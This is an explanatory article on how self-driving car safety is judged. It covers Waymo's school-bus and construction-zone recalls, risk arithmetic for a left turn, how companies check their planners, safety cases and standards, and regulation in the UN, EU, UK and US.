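### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software also tries to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

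The first known case was on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus. The agency said earlier incidents of the same kind were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo identified the cause that month and updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17. In December, it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

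Austin's school district recorded 19 violations. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the district wrote that five of them came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses were picking up and dropping off students. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to.

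On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query can lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

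Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer break, when few school buses run. A citation also requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation, so a lack of citations doesn't prove that the cars always stopped.

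### Freeway construction zones

The second failure involved freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

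Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, in effect narrowing the cars' operational design domain, and decided on June 8 to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) shows that the remedy was still in development in mid-June. Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, filed a month before this one because the cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

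Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that nobody was injured in the construction-zone events, and that Waymo gave no details of them when it suspended freeway driving in May. The crash comparison on Waymo's hub could not have revealed the problem because it covers only surface streets and would have left out even a serious crash in one of these zones.

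All 13 entries date from three days, with one on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software and can make the same mistake at the same lane closure. A fleet could therefore drive millions of miles without a crash and then have several in one day.

### A low average and a rule without exceptions

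When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it also claimed "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). A fleet can have such a record and still break the school-bus law, because most illegal passes harm nobody. If one pass in 1,000 injured a child, the 25 violations recorded by schools in Austin and Atlanta would cause 0.025 injuries on average, too few to affect any crash rate. The Austin district recorded 19 of the 25, yet Waymo's hub shows no serious-injury crashes in the city, compared with three or four expected.

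A rate per mile also makes the violations look rarer than they are. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025, so its 12 citations amount to one per 1.5 million miles. But the cars drove most of those miles without meeting a stopped school bus. If they encountered 2,000 stopped buses in that time, they broke the law at least once per 170 encounters on average.

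By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show that the cars comply with the stop-arm rule at least 99.9 percent of the time. No number of encounters can show that they always will, because the rule in temporal logic is "always (stop arm out implies stay stopped)", and a single violation makes it false.

A programmed rule that overrides the policy could have prevented the fault behind the December recall, in which the software prioritized keeping out of the bus's way over staying stopped. But such a rule works only if the car correctly identifies a stopped school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case from January 12, 2026, almost two months after the update. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle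 to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A safety layer that accepted the worker's answer would also have let the car pass. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so a comparison with average human behavior would hardly have counted against the car.

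## Assembling and judging the whole safety argument

A proof about the driving software doesn't cover mistakes like the remote worker's in Austin, so developers have to combine methods. They can prove properties of the planner, use monitors to check some of the proof's assumptions during the drive, and count how often those assumptions fail on real roads. Together, these methods give an estimate of the remaining risk and an argument for accepting it.

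European regulators ask for such an argument before they approve a car, while US regulators mostly act afterwards. As of December 2026, neither demands a formal proof.

### Adding up the risk of one left turn

Suppose engineers have proved a planner safe for the left turn. If the car detects every relevant road user, everyone stays within the assumed limits and the hardware works, the ego vehicle hits nobody. A collision then requires at least one of these assumptions to fail, so

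P(collision) ≤ P(missed road user) + P(limit exceeded) + P(hardware fault).

The figures in this table are illustrative and describe no real car.

| Failure during the crossing | Illustrative probability | Share of the total | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car misses a road user | 1 in 100,000 | 90.8% | Recorded crossings that people have labeled |
| Someone exceeds the assumed limits | 1 in 1 million | 9.1% | Measured speeds and braking at intersections |
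| A hardware fault occurs | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | Failure rates of the components |

The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, or one crossing in 91,000. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each make ten such turns a day could have a collision every two or three days without exceeding this total.

Because of the proof, the planner adds nothing to the total. An unproved policy that collided on 5 of 1,000 simulated turns would add a term about 450 times the other three combined. Refining the proof further would achieve little. Halving the rate of missed road users would cut the total by almost half, while halving the rate of hardware faults would cut it by less than 0.1%.

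The inequality holds even if the failures are related, for example because rain affects both the cameras and other drivers. But an average can hide a dangerous condition. If 1 percent of crossings take place in heavy rain, and the car fails to detect someone on one in 2,000 of those, heavy rain accounts for half of the perception term. Excluding it from the operational design domain would remove nearly half of the total risk.

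The sum is an upper limit, since many missed road users are nowhere near the car's path. If only one miss in 100 led to a collision, the total would fall to about 1.1 in a million, and most of it would come from people who exceed the assumed limits. The developer would also have to measure the fraction of misses that lead to collisions.

A monitor can lower the perception term. If it catches nine out of ten misses early enough for the car to stop, the original total falls to about 2 in a million. But if it also stops the car needlessly on one crossing in 100, and one such stop in 10,000 causes a crash, that adds another 1 in a million.

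By the rule of three, supporting the first figure in the table takes 300,000 crossings without a miss, and supporting the second takes 3 million crossings without a violation. Each limit then holds with 95 percent confidence, but the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90 percent. Raising that to 95 percent takes about 370,000 and 3.7 million crossings. Someone also has to find the people the car missed, usually by going through the recordings, and the count will omit anyone who appears in no recording.

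The sum also includes only the failures that somebody thought of. Its three terms leave out mistakes by remote workers, such as the wrong answer in Austin, and programming errors in the proved planner.

### How companies check their planners

Waymo's cars have a validation layer that checks every path the driving model proposes. Waymo calls the layer independent and a "hard backstop", but also "AI-based", and says its techniques include reinforcement learning. Unlike the calculated safety layers described earlier, a learned checker can make mistakes, and it gives no guarantee unless someone proves a limit on those mistakes. In describing the layer, Waymo cites no such proof and gives no error rate.

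The driving model outputs an explicit list of objects and road features alongside its internal numbers, and Waymo says this list makes strong safety checks possible while the car drives. A checker can compare a path with a pedestrian's known position, but not easily with a pattern spread over thousands of numbers. However, the same model also produces signals for validating its own paths, so if it fails to detect a pedestrian, the checker may have no record of that person either. The checker could then catch planning errors but leave most of the perception term in place.

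Nvidia runs two sets of driving software side by side, which it describes as a "safety-certified perception and planning stack" and an end-to-end system that uses its Alpamayo model. In that description, Nvidia doesn't name the standard behind the certification, explain which system prevails when they disagree, or cite a proof. The version in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA is a driver-assistance system, so a human driver still has to supervise it.

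Marco Pavone, who leads Nvidia's self-driving research, said in the company's 2025 announcement of its Halos safety program that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Engineers traditionally verify each part and then combine the results, but a single network has no parts with separate specifications. The same announcement lists a certificate for the DriveOS operating system under the strictest level of ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics. That certificate doesn't establish that a driving policy running on DriveOS makes safe decisions.

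Mobileye restricts its planner with a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The proof behind these rules is public, so outsiders can look for gaps, as Koopman and colleagues did when they corrected the distance formula. The proof covers the rules but not Mobileye's sensors or the code in its cars.

Mobileye uses two redundant perception systems, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar (laser scanning). If each system independently missed a road user on one crossing in 1,000, both would miss the same person on about one crossing in a million. Testing the systems separately would then take thousands of crossings, instead of the millions needed to test them together. But if one miss in ten had a cause that affects both systems, such as heavy snow, the joint rate would be about one in 10,000, a hundred times as high.

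Tesla and Wayve rely more on end-to-end learning. They argue that hand-written rules and fixed boundaries between perception and planning discard information that a good driver would use. Tesla gives the example of a car that must choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Few people could write down a rule for this choice, though most can make it at a glance. Wayve also argues that a model with general driving skills can drive in a new city without a detailed map.

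The puddle example is a fair objection to rigid rules, because a checker that always forbade crossing the center line would make the car handle the puddle worse. But the example doesn't show how often the network chooses wrongly, and neither company has published a proof about its network or about a separate checker.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems can't meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has not published the comparison behind this claim, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants would favor Waymo because of its head start. The designs are also more similar than the dispute suggests, because Waymo also trains its model end to end, and developers can add a checker after any network that outputs a path, as long as the checker has a reliable list of the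 objects around the car.

### Safety cases

Most developers and regulators now organize the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence.

For the left turn, the main claim might be that the car collides on fewer than one in 50,000 crossings within its operational design domain. The argument is the sum above, and the evidence is the planner's proof, the labeled crossings, the traffic measurements and the component failure rates. A reviewer can challenge each part separately, for example by asking how many of the labeled crossings were at night.

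Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* adds that a developer must justify its acceptance criteria and methods of measurement. It classifies hazards as architectural, behavioral or operational. A failed sensor would be architectural, turning into too short a gap in traffic would be behavioral, and the remote worker's mistake in Austin would be operational.

Waymo uses twelve acceptance criteria to decide whether its software is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, it applies them before safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle models, and a steering committee and a safety board oversee the decision. The goal is "absence of unreasonable risk", and Waymo sets the targets in advance. The company acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to make a safety case.

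Waymo described this process in June 2025. In August, a software release introduced the school-bus fault. Either the review didn't cover that release, or it failed to find the fault.

A safety case can also go wrong because its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence that could have disproved a claim, and ask what the developer would have done if it had.

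### What the standards ask

Four standards shape most safety cases for self-driving cars, and each deals with a different part of the risk.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. For dangerous random hardware failures, the target at level D is less than one per 100 million hours. The standard recommends formal verification of software units at levels C and D but doesn't require it.

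A camera network that fails to detect a cyclist may have no fault in this sense, since every chip and program works as intended. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. Under this standard, developers look for conditions in which a working system isn't good enough, such as low sun, and reduce both known and unknown dangerous situations. In the illustrative calculation, the perception term, which falls mainly under ISO 21448, makes up 91 percent of the risk. The hardware term, which falls under ISO 26262, makes up 0.1 percent. A company that advertises only an ISO 26262 certificate may therefore have said little about the largest risk.

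ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to machine learning. It covers how developers choose and check the training data, test the network and watch for problems after release. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

UL 4600 covers the whole safety case. It lists topics that a developer must address or justify leaving out, from road users with unusual shapes to maintenance errors, and it calls for independent assessment. It also calls for indicators that would reveal a false claim once the car is in service. For the left turn, one indicator could be how often an oncoming driver has to brake hard. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate or require any particular method.

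None of the four requires a proof that the driving policy is safe. A proof can serve as evidence under any of them, but the developer still has to show that the proof's assumptions hold on the road.

### Approval under United Nations and European rules

The United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026 (number 185, according to the vehicle-rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) also centers on the safety case. It applies to cars, buses and trucks that do all the driving within a stated operational design domain, including those that may prompt a person to take over.

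Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case and show that their test tools, including simulators, are credible. They must also monitor the cars in service, report significant safety events and, as UN News notes, equip each car to store safety-relevant data. A Japanese official explained in a meeting report published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the regulation relies more on these duties than on strict pass-fail tests.

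The car must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, but nobody has a crash rate for such drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the draft guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard and does not favor any one approach. One company could compare its car with a model of a good driver in simulation, and another could use crash statistics. This flexibility suits a young technology, but it means two approved cars may have passed quite different tests.

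The regulation was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a UN official who gave January 2027. The later date fits the six months countries have to object under the 1958 agreement on vehicle rules. Countries in that agreement, including Japan and most of Europe, recognize one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong to a separate 1998 agreement, which has the same requirements but no mutual recognition.

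The European Union already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They require type approval, meaning that an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The 2022 text gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target and allows other measures. Showing that a vehicle meets this target from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's driverless total. A manufacturer therefore needs other evidence before approval. The law firm Covington expects the EU to bring the UN regulation into its own system soon after adoption (*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, Inside Global Tech, 2026).

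In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with smaller pilots before then. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, expects the UN rules to help make deployment possible there.

### Self-certification in the United States

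US manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall later. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these standards mainly address vehicles with human drivers. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. Some states add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for testing and deployment.

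On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The cars have no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla had certified that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry covers the process and data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to such a car. Even if the certification is correct, it doesn't show that a Cybercab can make an unprotected left turn safely.

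NHTSA is working on standards for the driving itself. The federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, set October 2026 for a first request for comments. NHTSA intends to define "behavioral competencies" and assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Transport Topics that officials aim to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends.

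The emphasis on repeatable tests comes from US law. A manufacturer can certify its own car only if the standard has a clear pass mark, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' group, argued in its comments on the UN draft. Safety cases fit self-certification poorly because two competent reviewers can disagree about one. But a driving system can pass fixed tests and still crash often in varied traffic, as Autoware did in the Michigan team's simulations.

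Congress has considered requiring safety cases for autonomous trucks and buses. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describe a bill that a House committee approved 62 to 2 in May. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for these vehicles. Manufacturers would then need a safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

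The SELF DRIVE Act would introduce safety cases for self-driving vehicles more broadly, but by June the committee responsible had not agreed on it. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected in Smart Cities Dive that the draft didn't require companies to submit their safety cases to the regulator routinely. Writing a safety case can help a company find its own mistakes, but it does little to protect the public if the regulator never reads it.

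### How to judge a claim

Suppose a developer announces that its car is "mathematically proven safe" at unprotected left turns. Six questions help to evaluate the claim.

1. Which property did the developer prove? If the claim is only that the car never causes a collision, ask how the developer defines fault. Ask also how often the car completes the turn.
2. Which situations does the proof cover? Check whether they include pedestrians and blocked views, which the Aachen study left out, and look for excluded starting positions.
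3. Which assumptions does it need? Ask for numbers, such as the top speed of pedestrians and the braking available on a wet road, and compare them with measurements from the streets where the car will drive.
4. Who or what checks those assumptions while the car drives? For a monitor, ask how many real failures it missed and how many false alarms it raised. Ask also whether it uses the same perception network as the planner.
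5. What happens when an assumption fails? The car needs a fallback that it can still complete at that moment, without stopping in the oncoming lane. If the fallback relies on a remote worker, ask what happens when the worker is wrong or a thousand cars call at once.
6. Which software version does the evidence describe? A proof about an unchanged checker can survive retraining of the driving policy. Measured perception errors don't carry over to a new perception network without further evidence.

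If nobody has measured how often the car overlooks a road user, the largest term in the sum is unknown, and the proof gives no useful limit on the risk of the turn. The missing measurement doesn't show that the car is dangerous.
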